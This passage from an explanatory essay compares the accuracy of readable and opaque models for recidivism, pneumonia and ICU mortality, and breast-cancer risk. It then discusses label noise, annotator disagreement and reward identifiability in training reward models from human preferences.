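Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. CatBoost's was 2.3 points higher than SLIM's on the training data but only 0.7 points higher on the test data, so most of its apparent advantage did not carry over to new cases. RisCanvi, a logistic regression and therefore a fairly simple model, did far worse than both. It was trained on a dataset about one-seventeenth the size, which suggests that better data mattered much more here than a more complex model.

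### What a large effort adds

The US National Institute of Justice ran a forecasting competition in 2021 that gives some idea of how accurate forecasts can be when many teams compete. According to the institute's *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, entrants trained their models on data about more than 18,000 people released to parole in Georgia, then forecast the chance that each of 7,807 others would reoffend in the first, second and third years. The institute judged accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% for everybody would score 0.25. The institute's *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge Results* lists 57 entries for the first year, 55 for the second and 60 for the third.

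The winners did substantially better than chance and than naive models based on demographics. The National Institute of Justice credited both their more advanced techniques and their extra data from Georgia's supervision agency. This comparison is weak evidence of how much accuracy a transparent model loses, because the naive models lacked the extra data and the "advanced" techniques included ordinary regression as well as random forests and neural networks. A fairer test would give a short score the same inputs as the winning entries.

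The competition is relevant to whether governments need to buy a proprietary score. Wheeler (2022), in *new paper an open source replication of a winning recidivism prediction model*, argues that researchers and data scientists at state agencies can build a good model themselves.

### When more information helps

Very short scores may match longer ones in Broward County because the public data contain little else of use. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got similar results: 64% accuracy for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for its own logistic regression. It then used two datasets with ten more risk factors per person, including employment and substance use. The extra information hardly changed the accuracy of people or the regression, but it improved the regression's AUC.

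The two measures give different results because accuracy depends only on yes-or-no predictions. Few people in these datasets had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best prediction was "no" for almost everyone. The same thing happens with violent crime in Broward County, where police rearrested 11% of the sample for it. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, but so was a rule that predicted no violent crime by anyone. Two models can therefore have equal accuracy even if one is much better at ranking people by risk.

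Ranking matters when an agency can supervise only some of the people it releases. In one dataset, 9% of people returned to prison. The half that the regression ranked as riskiest, using the additional factors, contained 80% of those who returned. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by an existing risk questionnaire and 58% when ranked by human judges. Because the model that improved with more inputs was a logistic regression, these results are a reason to use more inputs but not to use an opaque model.

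Lin and colleagues also showed that people did well in the original experiment partly because of its design. Algorithms clearly outperformed people when participants received no feedback and few defendants reoffended. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that several commentators still cite the original result as evidence that such instruments are no more accurate than lay people.

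### Rearrest as a biased label

Most of these studies count a new arrest as reoffending. Some people commit crimes without being caught, and police arrest others who have done nothing. Random mistakes of this kind would be label noise and would mainly shrink the gaps between models. But arrest rates differ between groups. Dressel and Farid noted that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences.

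Suppose 40% of released people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one and half in the other. The rearrest rates are then 30% and 20%. A model that gives people from the first neighbourhood a higher risk will predict arrests better, although they are no more likely to reoffend. More arrest data will only reinforce this error. A short score and an opaque one that predict rearrest equally well may therefore share the error, and their accuracy figures cannot reveal it.

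There is some evidence that simple models and COMPAS share faults in Broward County. Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists and COMPAS both wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones. The lists use only age, sex and past crimes, so the gap may arise because black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 recorded crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tested COMPAS and a plain logistic regression trained on the same data, and could not rule out that either predicts youth better than it predicts reoffending.

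Singh and Castillo counted people as reoffenders only if they received a new prison sentence and began serving it within five years, instead of relying on rearrest. They wrote the legal definition into an algorithm and checked its labels against those of justice department researchers. SLIM and CatBoost still performed nearly equally well, so the similar performance of simple and complex models does not depend on using arrests as the label. But convictions can also reflect unequal policing, since courts normally try only people the police have caught.

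### Equally accurate models that disagree about individuals

When Angelino and colleagues restricted CORELS to age and prior offences, it produced a different list, which predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three prior offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. But it predicts that a 19-year-old man with no prior offences will not reoffend, whereas the first list predicts that he will.

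Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how common such conflicts are. They took the best linear model for a Broward dataset, which was wrong about 32.7% of the training cases, and searched all linear models within one percentage point of it. They report two quantities:

- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one of these models would change. It was 44%.
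- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that switching to a single one of these models would change. It was 17%.

A model can change so many predictions with so little effect on accuracy because its new mistakes and new successes nearly cancel out. Out of every 100 people, the most different model got about nine wrong whom the best model had got right, and about eight right whom the best model had got wrong. Marx and colleagues prove that

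discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the best model) + margin,

which allows up to 66.4% in this case. Problems that are hard to predict thus leave the most room for disagreement.

Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across eight recidivism datasets. In the Broward data on violent crime, it affected 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants, so the choice of model mattered for a much larger share of African-American defendants.

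Singh and Castillo found less disagreement in Catalonia. They collected 78 readable models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The remaining 30% or so is most comparable to Marx and colleagues' ambiguity. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers searched for models. When Marx and colleagues looked only at 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions, their estimate of ambiguity fell from 44% to 10%, so searching a limited set of models can miss much of the disagreement.

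Accuracy does not determine which of these models to use. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with SLIM alone, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0% to 27.8% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, at 70.6%.

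### Mistakes in the inputs

Accuracy tests also don't measure some harms of secrecy, because even a sound model gives a wrong score if somebody enters the wrong facts. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported such a case in 2017. A New York parole board had refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found a wrong answer on the assessment form but could not show how much it had affected the score, because the company keeps the weights secret.

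Angelino and colleagues argue that COMPAS is especially prone to such errors because it needs more than 130 answers, many of which nobody can verify. Errors also occur with readable scores. Officials have miscalculated even the nine-factor Arnold PSA in serious criminal cases, and one mistake led to a lawsuit. But when the formula is public, a defence lawyer can correct the input and work out the new score.

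## Predicting illness and death: tables of measurements against medical images

Models usually receive hospital records as a table of meaningful facts, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and diagnosis, but they receive a mammogram as millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. Transparent models have lost little or no accuracy on the tables but a measurable amount on images.

### The pneumonia study

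In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression instead.

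The researchers had also trained a system that learns if-then rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Without that care, their risk is much higher than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would therefore have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

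The researchers could easily delete the rule, and they could change the sign of one weight in the logistic regression. They also knew how to remove the pattern from a neural network, for example by retraining it without the asthma variable. But they worried that the network might contain similar patterns nobody knew about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

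Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the project's other dataset to see whether a readable model could match the opaque ones. It covers 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died, with 46 facts about each. They used a generalised additive model, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

where p is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that turns one measurement into an amount to add or subtract. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues also added ten terms that each depend on two measurements, which a reader can inspect as a coloured map. One such term combines age and cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

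The baseline is about −2.197, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If a patient has both and every other term is zero, the total is at least about −0.847, and the predicted risk is at least 1 / (1 + e^0.847), or about 30%.

The researchers also used the method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained it on data from 195,901 patients, with 3,956 facts about each.

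| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 AUC on the same pneumonia dataset, so they were roughly as accurate as the additive model with pairs. Logistic regression did worse partly because medical experts had sorted its continuous inputs into ranges, such as ages 40 to 54. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

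The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone who looked at its asthma graph could see this. Other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern. The heart-rate graph showed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and nobody had one between 40 and 120, apparently because normal readings were coded as zero.

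A test on held-out patients could not have exposed the asthma problem. Those patients had received the same intensive care, so the rule made predictions about them more accurate, and removing it would probably lower the measured AUC. People found the problem because they could read the model.

Someone with medical knowledge still has to look at the graphs to find such faults. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, so a doctor can check them all. The readmission model has more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues suggest ranking them by how much they affect one patient's risk, since often fewer than 100 matter. This ranking explains the prediction for that patient, but a misleading term could go unnoticed until it affected someone whose case a doctor reviewed.

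### Scores that staff can add up

Many hospitals use point scores like those RiskSLIM produces for reoffending, with a chart that converts the total into a risk. Intensive care units have used such scores since the early 1980s, but researchers built most of them by combining statistical tests with many manual choices. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced GroupFasterRisk, an algorithm that chooses the measurements, cut-offs and points together.

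One of its scores predicts death in hospital from 15 facts, mostly the highest or lowest readings during the first 24 hours in intensive care. A patient might score as follows:

| Fact | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 77 | 11 |
| Cancer that has spread | Yes | 10 |
| On a ventilator | Yes | 9 |
| Highest blood urea nitrogen | 30 | 5 |
| Lowest blood glucose | 130 | 4 |
| Highest blood oxygen pressure | 200 | 4 |
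| The other nine facts | In the ranges that score zero | 0 |
| **Total** | | **43** |

The chart gives a risk of 6.4% for 43 points. A 40-year-old with the same readings would get no points for age, which makes the total 32 and the risk 2.1%.

The chart represents a logistic regression, p = sigmoid((total + w₀) / m), where w₀ and m are constants. Dividing by m allows the points to be whole numbers even though the weights they stand for are fractions. GroupFasterRisk first looks for an accurate logistic regression that uses few measurements. It then finds a varied set of others that predict about as well, and rounds the weights of each to whole numbers in a way that preserves its accuracy. Doctors can choose among the resulting scores. They can also require that risk never falls as a measurement worsens, and such requirements made the scores more accurate on data from other hospitals.

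Zhu and colleagues trained the scores on 30,238 patients and tested them on a separate database, eICU, from other medical centres.

| Score | Measurements used | AUC on eICU |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.844 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.859 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | 0.871 |

OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE IV are existing severity scores, so the table mainly shows how much an algorithm can improve a short score by optimising it. Zhu and colleagues also compared their scores with opaque models on the first database. Random forests had the highest AUC, though the researchers describe GroupFasterRisk's performance as comparable. Random forests used about a million parameters, while GroupFasterRisk used at most 82.

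AUC measures only how well a score ranks patients, but a doctor deciding on treatment also needs the stated risk to be right. This property is called calibration. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk will die. SAPS II ranked the eICU patients almost as well as the newer 15-measurement score but predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred. The newer score predicted a total within 5% of the actual number for both men and women.

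### Comparisons across many studies

Caruana and Zhu both tested methods they had helped develop. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) excluded papers that introduced a new method. They collected 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning on clinical data, and extracted 282 AUC comparisons.

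They rated a comparison as having a low risk of bias only if it tested the models soundly and treated them equally, for example by starting both from the same predictors and handling continuous measurements in the same way. A common flaw was tuning a model's settings on all the data, including the cases later used to test it. Flexible models gain most from this, because they can adapt to the quirks of the test cases.

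The reviewers measured the gap on a logit scale, log(AUC / (1 − AUC)), because AUC cannot exceed 1. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, machine learning was ahead by 0.34, enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81. In the 145 with a low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, the interval for machine learning would be about 0.71 to 0.78, so either method could still have a small advantage.

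The better-designed studies may also have differed from the others in the problems they studied, so bad testing may not explain the whole gap. The studies were typically small, with a median of 1,250 patients and eight events, such as deaths, for each predictor considered. Machine learning might do better with more data or more predictors. The review's 23 comparisons with over 100 predictors all had a high risk of bias, yet their median difference was only −0.005. Like Rudin, Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that machine learning works best on problems with little noise, and they note that clinical predictions are often noisy.

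Later reviews of single conditions give less consistent results. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covered models that predict when reopening a blocked artery will not help a stroke patient. It found a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning, but the machine-learning results varied far more, from 0.65 to 0.98. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, on a complication of stomach surgery, found an AUC of 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression. The machine-learning figure comes from only two studies, and the difference was not statistically significant.

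Opaque models for tables have also improved since 2019. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, takes a table of past cases as a prompt and predicts the outcomes of new ones. According to *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, it beat all earlier methods "by a wide margin" on datasets of up to 10,000 cases. Its advantage on clinical data is much smaller. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared it with twelve older methods on twelve tasks, using groups of 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best older method on only two tasks, and most differences in AUC were within 0.02. Because some of the older methods were also opaque, this is evidence of what the newest networks add, but it doesn't directly measure how much accuracy is lost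 by using a readable model.

In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients whose true risks were known and measured how far each model's predictions fell from those risks. Three networks, including a newer TabPFN, were equivalent to a penalised logistic regression in 40 to 44 of the 48 main scenarios. They were better only with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%. The margin for equivalence was so wide that even perfect predictions counted as only equivalent in 12 scenarios.

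In the same simulation, the additive model was the least accurate model when trained on 200 patients. Its average error was 4.3 to 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 to 4.0 for the logistic regression. An additive model needs enough data to determine the shape of its curves, so although it did very well with thousands of pneumonia patients, it may be a poor choice for a small clinic.

### Mammograms

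Predictions of breast cancer are noisy too, but a simple model that uses mammograms has only raw pixels as input. So far, neural networks have been best at finding useful features in such images.

Mirai, a neural network trained on mammograms from 56,786 patients, predicts breast cancer risk one to five years ahead. In the first stage, an image network turns each of the four standard views, two of each breast, into a grid of features. In the second, another network combines the grids into a risk estimate. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) aimed to replace the second stage with one that people can interpret.

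When given mirrored images, so that a patient's two breasts looked identical, Mirai predicted low risk every time, even for images containing lesions that needed attention. This showed that it relied on differences between the left and right breast. AsymMirai therefore keeps Mirai's image network and compares the features at matching locations in the two breasts. In each of the two pairs of views, it finds the small window where the features differ most, then averages the two differences to produce a score. A radiologist can see which windows produced the score.

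Donnelly and colleagues tested both models on the same patients, 16,314 of them for the one-year prediction and fewer for the later years.

| Years ahead | Mirai AUC | AsymMirai AUC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so AsymMirai lost about a quarter of Mirai's advantage over guessing at five years. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports a study in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67 and the Tyrer-Cuzick clinical model, which does not analyse the image, had 0.61. The patients were different, but simplifying Mirai lowered its AUC by nearly as much as Mirai's lead over Tyrer-Cuzick in that study.

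These figures describe AsymMirai working alone. In some of its false alarms, the window marked a difference caused by an implant or poor positioning, which a radiologist could recognise and discount. Mirai also gave a high risk to two of the three false-alarm patients Donnelly and colleagues illustrate, but gave no way to see why. A radiologist using AsymMirai might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, though the AUC comparison did not test this.

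AsymMirai did much better for patients in whom it marked nearly the same place in successive mammograms, with a three-year AUC of 0.92. There were only 183 of these patients, and they may have been easier for any model to assess. AsymMirai is also only partly transparent, because it shows where the breasts differ but an opaque network still determines what counts as a difference.

Prototype networks divide the work in a similar way. They compare patches of a new image with patches stored from training images as typical of each class, then add up the weighted similarities. A reader can see that the network identified a bird because its head resembled a particular sparrow's head, but not how the network measured the resemblance. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues converted several standard image networks to this design and tested them on 200 species of birds. The conversion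 lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. Bird species labels have little noise, so the loss could be different for medical predictions.

### When the loss is worth it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that transparent models are not usually less accurate. She has worked on many high-stakes applications in healthcare and criminal justice, and writes that she has not yet found one that required a complete black box. People who can read a model also notice errors in the data, fix them and train a better model, a benefit missed by comparisons on a fixed dataset. In her work on New York's manhole fires, correcting the data brought significant improvements, although changing the algorithm had not.

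She also argues, as Angelino and colleagues did about COMPAS, that models with many inputs are more prone to data-entry mistakes. If staff enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time, a score with 142 inputs, such as APACHE IV, will contain at least one error for about 76% of patients, compared with about 10% for a score with ten inputs. This argument supports short models in particular, and it is weaker if software copies the readings automatically.

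The philosopher Alex John London instead puts accuracy before explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding why it works. They rely on such drugs because trials showed that patients benefited. Medical theories that seemed to explain a treatment have often turned out to be wrong. London therefore thinks regulators should require careful tests of a system's accuracy and reliability in its intended use, and should not give up accuracy to obtain an explanation.

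The two positions rarely conflict on tables of measurements, because a readable model is usually about as accurate. They do conflict on mammograms, where choosing AsymMirai over Mirai would mean ranking some women who later develop cancer below women who don't. London's argument is strongest here, provided that the tests resemble the intended use. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that Mirai's C-index, a measure similar to AUC, was 0.76 to 0.81 on test sets from the US, Sweden and Taiwan. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports only 0.63 for Mexican women. That drop is larger than the accuracy lost by simplifying the model, so a hospital can't assume that either model's published accuracy will hold for its own patients.

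The pneumonia study is harder to reconcile with London's position. The asthma rule would have improved the neural network's score on past records. A clinical trial could have revealed the problem, but only after doctors had sent high-risk patients home. Researchers found it by reading the rules, before any patient was put at risk.

A third option is to keep the opaque model and explain it afterwards. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) defends this with tests in which an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. New predictors built from the explanations came close to the opaque model's accuracy. The paper also proves that one common method, which plots the average prediction against each input, gives the best possible additive summary when the inputs are independent. Medical measurements often aren't independent, since one failing organ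 can disturb several of them. Rudin objects that if an explanation is wrong about a tenth of cases, doctors can't know which explanations to trust.

This kind of explanation might still have revealed the asthma pattern, because the neural network's average prediction would have been lower for patients with asthma. But it would not have provided a direct way to correct the network. In the additive model, a doctor can delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model.

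## What changes when the label is a human preference between two texts

Simple models matched complex ones on court and hospital records partly because the outcomes were noisy and partly because people had already reduced each case to a few informative facts. Human preferences between two texts are noisy too, but a reward model starts from raw text, which, like a mammogram, has not been reduced to such facts.

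### How often people agree

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained reward models on comparisons between summaries, and its labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another only slightly more often, on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but they agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed.

Agreement varies with the people and the task. Ouyang and colleagues found 77.3% agreement among labellers who had supplied no training data and 72.6% among those who had. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% on 300 pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists published rates of 81% for MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and 66% for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers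 at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

People also contradict themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

An agreement rate is not itself the highest accuracy that a reward model can reach. Suppose 84% of labellers prefer the more popular response in every pair. A model that always picks the popular response is right 84% of the time, but two labellers agree only 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. Now suppose that labellers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. They again agree 73% of the time, but the best possible model is also right only 73% of the time. In general, if A is the agreement rate,

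A ≤ highest possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

This range applies when the labellers come from one pool and judge independently, each test pair has one label, and the model sees only the texts.

| Comparisons | Agreement | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (*The Coin Flip Judge?*) | 66% | 66–78% |
| Summaries (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*) | 72% | 72–83% |
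| InstructGPT, training labellers (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| InstructGPT, other labellers (Ouyang and colleagues) | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| MT-Bench (*The Coin Flip Judge?*) | 81% | 81–89% |

The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted their training labellers' preferences 72.4% of the time. That may be the best accuracy any model could reach, or it may be about 11 points below it. We would be equally uncertain about a transparent model with the same score.

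Researchers can narrow the range by collecting many labels for each pair, but they need to reserve some annotators for the test. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) computes its limit from half of the annotators and tests models on the other half, because a limit computed from the test labels would fit their noise. Under this method, a score above the limit suggests a mistake, such as leaked test labels, rather than superhuman performance.

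Some published agreement figures come from data from which researchers have removed much of the disagreement. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three closest together, and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept all the judgements in two other datasets and found kappas of 0.27 and 0.39.

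### How noise hides a difference between models

Randomly flipped labels shrink the gap between two reward models just as they do for other models. If careless labelling flips a share p of the test labels, a reward model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = p + a(1 − 2p),

so every gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 2p. With p = 0.25, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5%, and one with 90% scores 70%. The second model makes twice as many mistakes but appears only 2.5 points worse.

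A flip rate of 25% is at the noisy end of the range. Two labellers who each err that often would agree on 62.5% of pairs, which is about how often Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed. If labellers agreed on 72.6% of pairs, the flip rate would be about 16%, and the five-point gap would appear as 3.4 points.

In a test of 2,000 pairs, each model's score has a standard error of about one point. If researchers test the two models on different samples, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% margin of 2.8 points either way, which is wider than the 2.5-point gap. Testing both models on the same pairs is more sensitive, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference. If the models' mistakes are independent, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points, and the test would usually detect the gap. It would still usually miss a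 true gap of two points, which label noise shrinks to one. Equal scores on noisy labels are therefore weak evidence that two reward models are equally good.

Real labellers probably make more mistakes when the responses are similar. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this by setting the chance of a correct label to sigmoid(β × difference in true score), where a higher β means better labelling. With β = 1, labellers are right 95% of the time when two responses are three points apart, but 62% of the time when they are half a point apart. Two good reward models are likely to differ mostly on close pairs. On pairs half a point apart, the measured accuracy gap between the models is a quarter of the true gap.

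The formula also fails if labellers all make the same mistake. Anthropic did not expect its crowdworkers to check many facts, and they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A reward model that learned to reward such links would score higher on these labels than one that penalised the links.

Noise in the training labels may do less harm here. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped up to 30% of the labels and found that some flipping did not reduce the reward models' accuracy. This weakens the argument that noise leads analysts to choose simple models. A large network already trained on language may learn the pattern behind tens of thousands of noisy comparisons, whereas one trained from scratch on a few thousand patients might overfit.

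### Text has no ready-made columns

A readable formula for predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer needs inputs such as whether each answer is clear or misleading. Unlike a defendant's age, these attributes aren't already on record, so the formula usually has to rely on a neural network to score them, and that scoring is opaque.

*Dataset Featurization* (2025) used a language model to find 50 features described in plain English and fitted a linear model to two preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, "includes educational content" had the largest weight, 0.283, and "implies a misunderstanding" had a weight of −0.215. In SHP, which comes from online forums, "conveys surprise or unexpectedness" had the largest weight, 0.217. A developer who reads these weights can consider whether to reward an assistant for sounding surprised.

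The scoring network is opaque and can also add noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that language models used as judges were 86% consistent when they repeated a comparison, and that different judges agreed 76% of the time. The judges compared whole responses, so scores for narrower attributes may be more consistent.

Simple measurements can still help a network. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, and none reached an AUC of 0.74 from the text alone. The best model reached 0.84 when they added four features of each response: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. A network could in principle compute a feature like length from the text, so the gain suggests that the text-only models missed useful information. Each feature had a weak effect on its own, and the interactions between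 them mattered, so a plain weighted sum of the four would probably do much worse.

### Random noise and lasting disagreement

An annotator can disagree with the others without being wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data (an ambiguous text), the task (unclear instructions) and the annotators (their backgrounds, tastes and errors). It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

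*Diverging Preferences* measured how much of the disagreement was due to error. Leaving aside cases where everyone's preference was slight or absent, annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
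|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, both responses addressed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One was 356 words long and the other 53, and neither length is wrong.

A single reward averages over people with different tastes. Suppose 60% of people always prefer the short response and 40% always prefer the long one. A formula with one weight for length can match only one group, so it predicts at most 60% of choices, however many labels it is trained on. The Bradley-Terry model would score the short response log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher, just as if everyone had the same slight preference for it. An opaque network given only the text has the same 60% limit, so transparency does not cause this loss. Two readable formulas,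 one for each group, would predict every choice. A network does better only if the prompt contains clues about who is asking, because a formula with fixed weights cannot use them.

In practice, reward models can favour one response more strongly than the Bradley-Terry calculation suggests. *Diverging Preferences* found that standard models favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every individual label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on spurious cues such as text format.

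Some disagreement comes from people who have no settled opinion. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random answers would have been less likely to push the results in one direction, and the researchers conclude that the inconsistency is systematic. Repeating a question to test consistency cannot reveal that annotators are judging different things. For example, one annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive".

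Other disagreements reflect lasting differences in values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among responses that expressed different values, such as a religious or a secular outlook. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, the values in their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60–80% of cases, none of four answers from one model expressed traditional values, or none put economic and physical security first.

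Most preference datasets consist of such answers, so they may contain few pairs that would reveal the difference between groups, and a reward model cannot learn a preference that is missing from its data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Developers can still lose the difference between groups if they reduce the labels to a majority vote. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such votes under-represent some social groups.

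### Different rewards that fit the same preferences

Even unlimited labels from people who agree may not determine the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that different rewards can fit the same preferences but imply different best policies.

In one of their examples, a system can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing. Losing is worth −10. If winning is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the system should take it. If winning is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the system should take the safe action. But in both cases, anyone comparing the outcomes would rank winning first, the safe outcome second and losing last. If people always choose the better outcome, no number of comparisons can distinguish the two rewards.

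Noise in people's choices helps show how much better one outcome is than another, because people choose the worse outcome less often as the difference grows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would choose safety over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if winning is worth 11 more, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9 more. An ordinary preference dataset does not repeat any comparison enough times to measure such rates.

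Adding a constant to the reward can also change the best policy. If each step towards a goal has a reward of −1, the best policy is to arrive quickly. Adding 2 makes each step worth +1, and the best policy is then never to arrive. Comparisons between equally long sequences of steps cannot reveal the change, because the constant cancels out. A chatbot that receives a single score for a single response avoids this problem, since the same response still scores highest. But if a system received a score for every turn of a conversation, it could learn to prolong the conversation or cut it short because of an arbitrary constant.

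Knox and colleagues propose a different model, in which people judge how far each action falls short of the best available one. They prove that enough preferences of this kind determine the best policies, but the method assumes that people can recognise the best action.

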